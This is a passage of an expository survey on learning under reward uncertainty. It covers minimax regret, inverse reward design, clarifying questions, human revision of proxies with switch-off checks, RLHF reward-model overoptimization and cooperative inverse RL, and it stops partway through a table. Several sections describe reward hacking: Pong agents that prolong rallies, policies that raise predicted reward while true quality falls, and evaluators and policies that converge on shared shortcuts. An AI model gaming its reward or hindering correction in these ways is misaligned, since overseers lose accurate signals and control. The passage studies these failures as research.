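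In the example, the list might start with only the attic reward. The robot cleans the attic, and the search finds a regret of 10 under the kitchen reward. With both rewards on the list, the best policy cleans both rooms with probability 10/11 and only the kitchen with probability 1/11. Its regret is 3.64 under each reward, slightly better than the 4 from always cleaning both rooms. The search finds no reward that gives this policy a higher regret, so the procedure stops.

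The first calculation is about as easy as solving an ordinary MDP. The search is much harder because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. The exact method is therefore practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tried an approximation that lets these variables take fractional values. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10 percent.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) cites a proof that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every large problem. One way to reduce the work is to consider only policies that are best under some feasible reward. With A actions and S states, there can still be as many as Aˢ of these, or 390,625 for 5 actions and 8 states.

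Oh and Kim divide the feasible set into regions, one for each of these policies, and their algorithm finds new policies by moving from one region to the next. Random problems with 64 states, 5 actions and 4 adjustable numbers in the reward had about 10,700 such policies on average. An approximate version of the algorithm came within 1 percent of the minimax regret in 33 seconds, while an earlier method failed to do so in 20 minutes. But these problems had far fewer adjustable numbers than the 320 needed to give each pair of state and action its own reward.

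### Choosing which reward to ask about

When the minimax regret is too high, the agent can ask for more information. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?". People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, but they can answer an equivalent question about a gamble. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, asking whether a clean attic is worth at least 6 is the same as asking whether the owner likes it at least as much as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst.

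The agent starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the minimax regret policy f, along with the adversary's reward and the policy g that is best under that reward.
2. If the maximum regret is acceptable, it stops and uses f.
3. Otherwise, for each state and action, it multiplies the gap between the two bounds by the larger of f(s, a) and g(s, a).
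4. It asks about the state and action with the highest product, with b halfway between the bounds.
5. It replaces one of the bounds with b, depending on the answer.

Suppose the reward for cleaning the cellar lies between 0 and 10, but neither f nor g ever goes there. The reward for the attic lies between 0 and 4, and f cleans the attic with frequency 0.9. Multiplying the width of each range by the frequency gives 0 for the cellar and 3.6 for the attic, so the robot asks about the attic. A simpler rule that always halves the widest range would ask about the cellar.

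Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the frequency-weighted rule, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to reach one it could prove optimal. Most of its uncertainty remained at the end, when the gaps still added up to 67.8 percent of their original total, compared with 15.6 percent under the simpler rule.

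They also simulated a data center that divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 900 state-action pairs, and answering each query would require a server to run computationally intensive simulations. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered 12 percent of the pairs. An agent that used maximin to choose both its policies and its queries queried 68 percent of the pairs and ended with worse policies.

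### What a written reward reveals

The data-center agent starts from bounds on the reward, but designers more often write a complete reward function. In inverse reward design, the agent treats that function as evidence about the true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer had certain training environments in mind and wrote a reward function, called the proxy, that leads to good behavior there. Their example is Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her proxy doesn't penalize it.

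Let V be the expected true reward, in the training environment, of a robot that follows the proxy. The model of the designer is

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V),

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

P(true reward | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the proxies she could have written, and it depends on the true reward.

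Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target, five steps over dirt or three steps over grass, and every step gives −1. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot over dirt or one that sends it over grass, and she writes the dirt proxy. If she dislikes grass, so that each grass step gives an additional −2, the dirt route is worth −5 to her and the grass route −9. With β = 1, she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.98. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass route is worth −3 and she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.12. A robot that started with even odds is now 89 percent sure that she dislikes grass.

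Neither training route crosses lava, so V and Z don't depend on what lava is worth to her, and the robot's posterior for lava equals its prior. Her proxy gives lava a weight of zero, but the robot doesn't take this as evidence that lava is harmless.

Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. In the other, the robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

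### Why uncertainty alone does not avoid the lava

Suppose the robot later has to choose between a three-step route that crosses one lava cell and a seven-step detour. It assigns equal probability to the lava having a reward of −10, 0 or 10.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Expected value | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 | 6 |
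| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | 14 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava. So does one that minimizes maximum regret, because it would miss a large reward by taking the detour if lava is worth 10. Only the maximin robot takes the detour. If the designer removes the possibility that lava is worth 10, all three robots take the detour. The robot's caution therefore depends on the decision rule and the list of candidate reward functions, and the proxy reward doesn't specify either.

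Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a worst-case rule they call risk-averse planning. The robot draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. They found that taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better, though Regan and Boutilier do not allow their adversary to do this. In a small sample, there may be no single reward that gives a low value to every dangerous kind of terrain, but there is probably at least one that does so for each kind.

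They also had to fix the zero point of each reward, for the reason given earlier. They tried three reference points, and the average behavior in training worked best. They acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

In the experiments, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognize each kind of terrain. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but later one gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. In the hardest versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer had no detector for lava.

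The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning reduced this share compared with following the proxy literally, and in the simple versions the robot avoided lava reliably. All methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained to recognize dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. Because the experiments used programmed proxies in place of a human designer, they test the inference and planning but not the model of how people write rewards.

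### Asking the designer to compare proxies

The robot mostly learns from the written proxy reward which behavior is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts the assistant's reward until it picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, because the assistant never picks one by mistake. The next time, it books a cheaper overnight flight.

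Their method asks Alice to choose between rewards that lead to inferior behavior. One query offers two rewards that both ignore stops. The first leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, and the assistant infers that she dislikes flying overnight. She can judge each reward by the flight it selects, so she doesn't have to evaluate its numbers.

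The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain about the true reward:

information gain = entropy of her predicted answer − expected entropy of her answer if the true reward were known.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The second term rules out questions that Alice would answer at random. If a question has two options and the agent can't predict which one she will choose, the first term is 1 bit. But if she would choose at random, the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

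In a *discrete query*, the agent offers the designer a small set of complete rewards, which it builds one reward at a time, adding the most informative each time. In a *feature query*, it fixes most of the reward's weights and asks the designer to set the rest, for example with a slider. Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds with simulated designers on flight booking and on navigation in a grid with 20 objects. They then tested the agent in 100 new environments.

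Even small, randomly chosen queries led to better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five of them. Choosing the queries by information gain improved the results substantially. Building each query one reward at a time worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, combines this approach with risk-averse planning. Like the earlier work, it starts from a set of possible proxies instead of one that a person has already written.

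Information gain can still favor a useless question. In the example with the attic and the kitchen, a reliable answer gives 0.72 bits and is worth 2. Suppose the robot also has no idea whether the owner prefers the red bucket or the blue one. Asking about the buckets would give a full bit, but the answer would be worth nothing if the choice of bucket makes no difference to any plan.

### One reward for each environment

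Designers can also provide more information by dividing up their own work. Normally, a designer looks for a single reward that works in all the training environments, and fixing the behavior in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The agent combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

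P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × product over environments of P(proxy | true reward, environment).

The formula assumes that, given the true reward, the designer writes each proxy independently of the others.

Unlike the two earlier methods, this one has been tested with people. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds. In another, 60 participants set rewards for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants in both studies designed rewards both separately and jointly. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it as much easier.

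Part of this advantage might have come from the Bayesian inference, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. Designing rewards separately still led to significantly lower regret.

Further studies with grid worlds, drawing on five kinds of terrain, showed when separate design helps. Its advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four kinds. Separate and joint design performed about equally with two kinds, where the trade-off is easy either way, and with all five, where each separate problem is as hard as the joint one. Separate design saved significant time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

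Participants took longer to find a reward in environments where few rewards were suitable, but the rewards they found had lower regret in new environments, because fewer wrong rewards fit the original environments. The studies leave out a difficult part of a real designer's job, deciding what the robot should do, because participants saw the desired path and only had to find a reward that produced it.

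### Deciding when a language model should ask

Recent work applies the value of information to assistants built on language models, which have to decide whether to act on a vague request or ask about it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model list possible user intentions, assign them probabilities, and predict how the user would answer each candidate question. The assistant then calculates

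net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking.

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. In one task, it sees five of a user's past flight choices and has to predict the next one. The user's choices follow a hidden reward function over eight features, such as price and number of stops, so the questions are in effect reward queries.

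Dong and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler rules for each condition. The table shows average scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a guessing game that mixes animals with medical diagnoses.

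| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost of asking, never asking was the best alternative to the assistant's rule. If the assistant's probabilities were right, its rule would do at least as well on average, because the assistant asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Unless the rule did worse by chance, the assistant must have overestimated what it would learn. The models' probabilities were in fact less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals.

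Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a similar method, called REVOIR, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also tested a version that maximizes information gain minus a penalty for asking. On ambiguous factual questions, this version gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked more questions. REVOIR also accounts for the chance that a user may correct a wrong answer, and it asks less when corrections take little effort.

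On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Like the agent that considers one observation at a time, REVOIR plans only one question ahead, so it can miss the combined value of two questions.

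Another option is to train the model to ask good questions, so that it doesn't have to calculate their value each time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a method where the model generates several questions, a simulated user answers them, and training reinforces the questions whose answers provide the most information. The reward is information gain, so it doesn't directly measure whether the answer improves the model's actions.

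### When the true reward is not among the candidates

All these methods assume that the agent's candidate rewards include the true one, or something close to it. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails, by giving the simulated designer a reward with interactions between features while the agent assumed that each feature contributed separately. After its queries, the agent had little uncertainty left but high regret in new environments. An agent that allowed for interactions did well with the same kind of queries.

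This failure is hard for the agent to detect, because a shrinking posterior looks like successful learning. Minimax regret has the same problem, since its guarantee covers only the rewards in the feasible set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colors represents what Alice wants, so no amount of inference would find her reward.

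Active queries also can't reveal the value of something, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to address this.

### When people make mistakes

The model of the designer can also be wrong. It assumes that her errors are random and less frequent when they would matter more. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but wrongly believes the robot would get stuck on it. She writes a dirt proxy for each of five environments like the one above. Each proxy favors the wrong conclusion by about 8 to 1, and the agent treats them as independent, so together they favor it by about 38,000 to 1. Designing a proxy for each environment separately reduces the effect of random errors, but it makes the agent more confident in a mistake the designer repeats.

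The agent also has to know which environments Alice had in mind. If she considered lava and gave it a weight of zero because the robot is heatproof, but the robot assumes she overlooked it, the robot will take unnecessary detours.

Answers to queries can be unreliable too. The robot in the earlier example is 80 percent sure its owner cares about the attic. The next table shows how much one answer is worth to it if the owner names the right reward only some of the time.

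| Chance that the answer is right | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0 |

If the owner's answers are wrong 10 percent of the time, the value of asking is halved. If she is right less than two thirds of the time, the robot should clean the attic whatever she says, so it has no reason to ask. A robot that assumes her answers are always right would still give up as much as 2 units of reward for an answer.

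Unreliable answers are a more basic problem for minimax regret. If the owner could give either answer under either reward, her answer rules out neither, and the minimax regret does not change. Treating her answer as certain is also risky. Suppose the agent knows that a reward lies between 0 and 8, and its true value is 5. If she mistakenly says that it is less than 4, the agent will ask only about values between 0 and 4 from then on and can never correct the error. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also point out that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value, the same confusion that made an earlier agent stay forever at an intermediate goal.

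## Revising the objective while the agent is running

The agents in the last section collect evidence about the reward before acting on it. People can also let an agent start work and change its objective as they see the results. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes ordinary reward design this way, with designers alternating between evaluating a reward function and optimizing it until they find it acceptable.

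Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze what such revisions can achieve. They use the same model in which a fixed, incomplete proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low, including the compactness condition that makes the loss certain. They also assume that the human's utility U is concave, so a blend of two states is worth at least the average of the two, and that the constraint C is convex, so a blend of two feasible states is feasible.

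In their recommender system example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the squares of these values can total at most 100. Utility is the sum of the four values, which starts at 16 and can reach 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5).

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that its proxy doesn't mention. The human then gives it her true utility, with every omitted attribute set to its starting value:

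proxy utility = U(named attributes, starting values of the omitted attributes).

In every state the robot can reach, the omitted attributes keep their starting values. Proxy utility therefore equals true utility, so increasing one increases the other. This is Proposition 2 of the paper, and it follows directly from the definition.

The restriction prevents losses but can also prevent gains. Suppose the proxy includes revenue and engagement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the squares of revenue and engagement can sum to at most 2, so the recommender can't improve on the starting values of 1 and 1. If the proxy includes revenue and diversity instead, the recommender can move to (5, 1, 5, 7), for a utility of 18. Utility can also rise when the recommender starts with unused resources. From (1, 1, 1, 1), changing only revenue and engagement takes it to (7, 7, 1, 1), with a utility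 of 16, compared with 14.1 for the unrestricted recommender.

The hard part is building a robot that leaves alone the many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite attempts to limit the robot's overall effect on the world. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a large penalty for making the world differ from how it would have been without the robot. Such a broad penalty also discourages changes that people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that a robust version will remain difficult to build.

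### Checking at regular intervals

The other remedy lets the robot change anything but has a human check on it. After every interval of length δ, the following happens:

1. The human sees every state that the world has passed through so far.
2. She sends the robot a proxy, which may be the old one or a new one, or a signal to switch off.
3. If the robot is on, it moves the world toward higher proxy utility until the next check. If it is off, it changes nothing.

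If the human always sends the same proxy, the setup is the same as in the original model, except that she can now switch the robot off before it does any harm, so a loss is no longer certain. The outcome depends on how much the robot is sure to achieve before she has to switch it off.

According to Proposition 3, revising the objective guarantees no gain if the model assumes only that the robot increases proxy utility, because the robot can do so very destructively. Suppose the recommender raises revenue by 0.01 per day while reducing diversity by 100 per day. Diversity would be gone within two hours, in exchange for less than 0.001 of revenue, and proxy utility would rise the whole time. However short the interval between checks, some combination of rates makes the first interval harmful. The only plan that is safe against every such robot is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

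Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying, because the robot in the proof destroys diversity for almost no benefit. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which moves to a feasible state only if no less disruptive feasible state has at least as much proxy utility. A state is less disruptive than another if it changes no attribute by more and at least one by less. For example, an efficient recommender would not go from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (1.1, 1, 0, 7), because (1.1, 1, 6.98, 7) has the same proxy utility and leaves diversity almost intact.

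This assumption rules out wasteful actions but not side effects. For example, an efficient robot won't break a vase for no reason, but it may break one if that saves a second.

### Naming the attributes that matter most right now

If the robot is efficient, the human can guarantee an improvement by choosing the right attributes for the proxy. She can choose them by their sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on an attribute. In the recommender, one more unit of an attribute always adds 1 to utility and uses budget at a rate of twice the attribute's current value, so an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The table shows the recommender moving resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

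| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 19.5 |

At the start, putting a unit of budget into revenue adds 0.5 to utility, and taking that unit from diversity subtracts only 0.07. The exchange stops raising utility at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 0.1. The human should then stop the recommender or change its proxy. If she misses this point and finds the recommender at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), she can name diversity and well-being in the proxy instead, and the recommender will move back.

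Theorem 3 states the general rule. Suppose the proxy names the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities and again equals true utility with the other attributes held at their current values. Then there is a neighborhood of the current state in which every efficient move that raises proxy utility also raises true utility. An efficient robot spends all the budget it frees on the named attributes, and near the current state each transferred unit adds more true utility than it removes. The sensitivities change as the world changes, but the effect of this on utility grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows linearly, so the gain is larger for small enough moves.

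The rule can stop before reaching the best state. If the proxy can include at most J attributes, improvement is guaranteed only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. Suppose the recommender is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21) and the proxy can include two attributes. The first three attributes each have a sensitivity of 0.125, and the fourth, well-being, has a sensitivity of 0.07. Taking budget from well-being would raise utility, but if the proxy includes revenue and engagement, the recommender may take the budget from diversity instead, which lowers utility. The human therefore has no safe proxy to send, even though utility is 19.2 and could reach 20.

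### How fast the robot may move

The human only checks from time to time, so the robot must not leave the safe neighborhood between checks. Proposition 4 guarantees an improvement if

maximum speed × time between checks ≤ radius of the safe neighborhood.

Suppose the recommender follows the path in the table, moving a distance of 1 per day in the space of the four attributes. Utility peaks after 6.4 days and returns to its starting value of 16 after 12.9 days. Designers who check after a week find a utility of 19.97. If the recommender becomes twice as fast and they still check weekly, they find a utility of 14.5, which is lower than at the start.

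Designers also cannot assume the recommender will follow that path. An efficient recommender could reduce only diversity and raise only revenue, and utility would then return to 16 after only 9.1 days. The safe neighborhood must account for every efficient path, and it shrinks as the sensitivities approach each other. Near the best state, the human must therefore check more and more often or stop a little early.

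### Combining both remedies

Neither remedy is guaranteed to reach the best state on its own, but Proposition 5 shows that a combination of the two converges to it. At each check, the human names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot keeps all the others fixed until the next check.

| Named attributes | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
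| Revenue and diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| Engagement and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

This method reaches the best state in three rounds from (4, 4, 4, 7.21), where the earlier rule got stuck. The human can now name well-being, the attribute with spare budget, and the robot can't take that budget from diversity.

The proof first shows that the process can end only when every attribute has the same sensitivity and the whole budget is in use. Otherwise, naming two attributes with different sensitivities, or any two while some of the budget is unused, would raise utility further. At that point, a unit of budget adds the same utility wherever the robot uses it, so moving it around can't help. Because U is concave and C is convex, this is true of large moves as well as small ones, so no feasible state is better.

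### What the human must know, see and be able to change

To choose a proxy, the designer has to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those she leaves out, so she needs to know how much each is worth to her and how much budget it uses. Regular updates help a designer who can't fit everything into one proxy, but not one who has never thought of an attribute, such as vases, because she won't notice that its sensitivity has risen.

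The model also assumes that she sees the state of the world fully and accurately, but the recommender's designers can hardly measure community well-being. Suppose they can see the other three attributes, and the system takes all its extra budget from well-being. By the time it reaches (5, 5, 7, 1), they have seen revenue and engagement rise from 1 to 5 while diversity stayed at 7. Utility is now 18, which is above its starting value but already down from a peak of 19.4, and the designers see no reason to intervene. Real feedback is also late, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, and the agent may not know whether it applies to one state or a sequence of states.

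Finally, the human's signals must have their intended effect. In the model, the world stops changing when she switches the robot off, and a new proxy can undo any earlier change. With a better objective, a recommender might be able to restore diversity, but a robot can't restore a broken vase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust its proxy, and whether it does so depends on its incentives.

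Updates could also reduce how much information the designer has to supply. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn the designer's preferences from the environment itself. In the paper's toy case, the minimum information required would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits if the agent could first report which group of outcomes is attainable. But the theorems cover only fixed rewards, and the paper leaves open when continual updating can avert catastrophe.

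### Retraining reward models

Developers already revise the objective during training in some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic version, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. As the language model's answers drift away from the ones people compared, the predicted reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

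In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues compared collecting preferences throughout training with collecting them only at the start, and found that continued feedback worked better. With early preferences alone, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

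*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem for an idealized form of online RLHF. In each round, the current policy produces two answers to a new prompt, a preference oracle picks one, and the learner updates its policy using all the comparisons so far. Under assumptions the text calls mild, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Average regret per round then falls roughly as 1/√T, so running a hundred times as many rounds reduces it to about a tenth.

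Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing a language model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human and also measured true quality. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models it learned from had 70 million. In each round, the simulated human compared answers to 1,000 instructions.

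Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward that the language model optimizes | Latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point of the language model | Latest version, a blend of versions, or the original | The original was the most robust |

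The KL divergence measured how far optimization had moved the language model from its original version. In the first round, true quality collapsed once this distance passed about 200 and ended up below zero on the scale used. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances with every way of combining the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging all the reward models or using the lowest of their scores worked almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

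A language model that had already overoptimized its reward was hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest version, average quality in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero, even though the reward model had received new data. Blending the latest version with earlier ones led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. The most robust design restarted from the original language model after each round. Developers can do this in training, but they can't reset the world after an agent has acted in it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for updating the reward than for updating it in the middle of a task.

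Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated retraining converges. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimizing a policy for it and then retraining it on the resulting answers gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model under three conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slight change in reward can lead to a very different best policy.

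### Updating more often

Shorter intervals between updates help in training, as they do in the recommender example. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters:

- In the offline version, the original model produces all the answers, and the developers train the reward model once.
- In the periodic version, they train a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons.
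- In the online version, they adjust both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.
- In the information-directed version, they also choose which answers to compare.

In the information-directed version, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair the human would choose. The algorithm then has the human compare the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. When the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

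This version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline version achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. Their experiments again used a reward model in place of a human, this time one trained on real human choices, and the same model scored the results. The experiments therefore measure how efficiently the system learns a simulated person's preferences, but they don't test how it handles real people's mistakes or changes of mind. The paper also omits details needed to reproduce the results.

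Earlier online algorithms updated frequently, but their performance still collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, but they don't establish whether overoptimization had caused the collapse. Stopping early or learning more slowly also prevented the collapse, but led to worse final performance.

*CoRe* (2026) also applies the idea to video generators, continually retraining the reward model on the generator's current samples. It argues that the main problem with a fixed reward model is a lack of supervision on the new cases that optimization produces, rather than inaccuracy as such. The acid in the floor-cleaning example was such a case.

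However, a reward model can be updated on new samples without new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, describes a method in which the reward model improves by self-supervision on the policy's current answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on the same shortcuts. The recommender's designers avoid this in theory because each new proxy reflects what they value in the current state. If they let the system rewrite its own proxy from its revenue figures, more frequent updates would give it no new information about community well-being.

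## Learning the reward in a shared game with the human

In the last section's models, the human revises the robot's objective, but that objective gives the robot no incentive to seek the revision. An assistance game instead makes the human a second player. She and the robot receive the same reward, but only she knows the reward function at the start, so both gain if the robot learns it.

### Two players with one reward

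*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the original assistance game, abbreviated CIRL. The paper starts from a flaw in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's fixed goal is to maximize her reward, even though it doesn't know at first what that reward is.

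The game is an MDP with three changes:

- The human and the robot each have their own set of actions.
- The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) depend on both players' actions.
- The shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on a parameter θ from a set Θ of possible values.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. They share the same reward, although the robot does not observe it.

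A solution is a pair of policies. The human's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the robot's can depend only on the history. The best pair maximizes the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. The definition includes no bonus for teaching or learning, but the human may teach and the robot may learn because both get more reward when the robot is better informed.

### Reducing the game to one planner's problem

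Cooperative games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable MDP, in which a single planner cannot see the whole state.

The planner is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know the reward parameter θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human knows the true θ and takes the action listed for it. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so a game with 100 world states and 6 possible rewards has only 600 hidden states.

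Some optimal robot policy therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each θ. But the reduction assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Suppose a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

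If θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who thinks only about her own turn makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, a robot that expects expert behavior concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Worth of her items | Robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
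|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She makes one of each in the optimal solution whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. This example proves that the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations can be a different kind of demonstration.

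Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot across a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstrator drives to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. An instructive demonstrator also visits other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after instructive demonstrations. It did best when it expected a moderately noisy demonstrator, because many reward functions share the same optimal route.

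### Removing an exponential cost

The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but many actions. If the human has |A_H| actions, there are |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules, and each coordinator action pairs one rule with one robot action. In a cooking task with two ingredients and six possible recipes, each player can add either ingredient or do nothing, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules and 729 × 3 = 2,187 coordinator actions.

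Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through the rules. Their algorithm plans backward from the last step, so at each stage it already has the robot's plan for responding to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can compute her best action for each θ directly:

value of a plan in s = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of [average value of the robot's next plan after a_H].

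Here s includes θ. The planner now chooses only among the robot's 3 actions, instead of among 2,187 options, and the solution is still optimal.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
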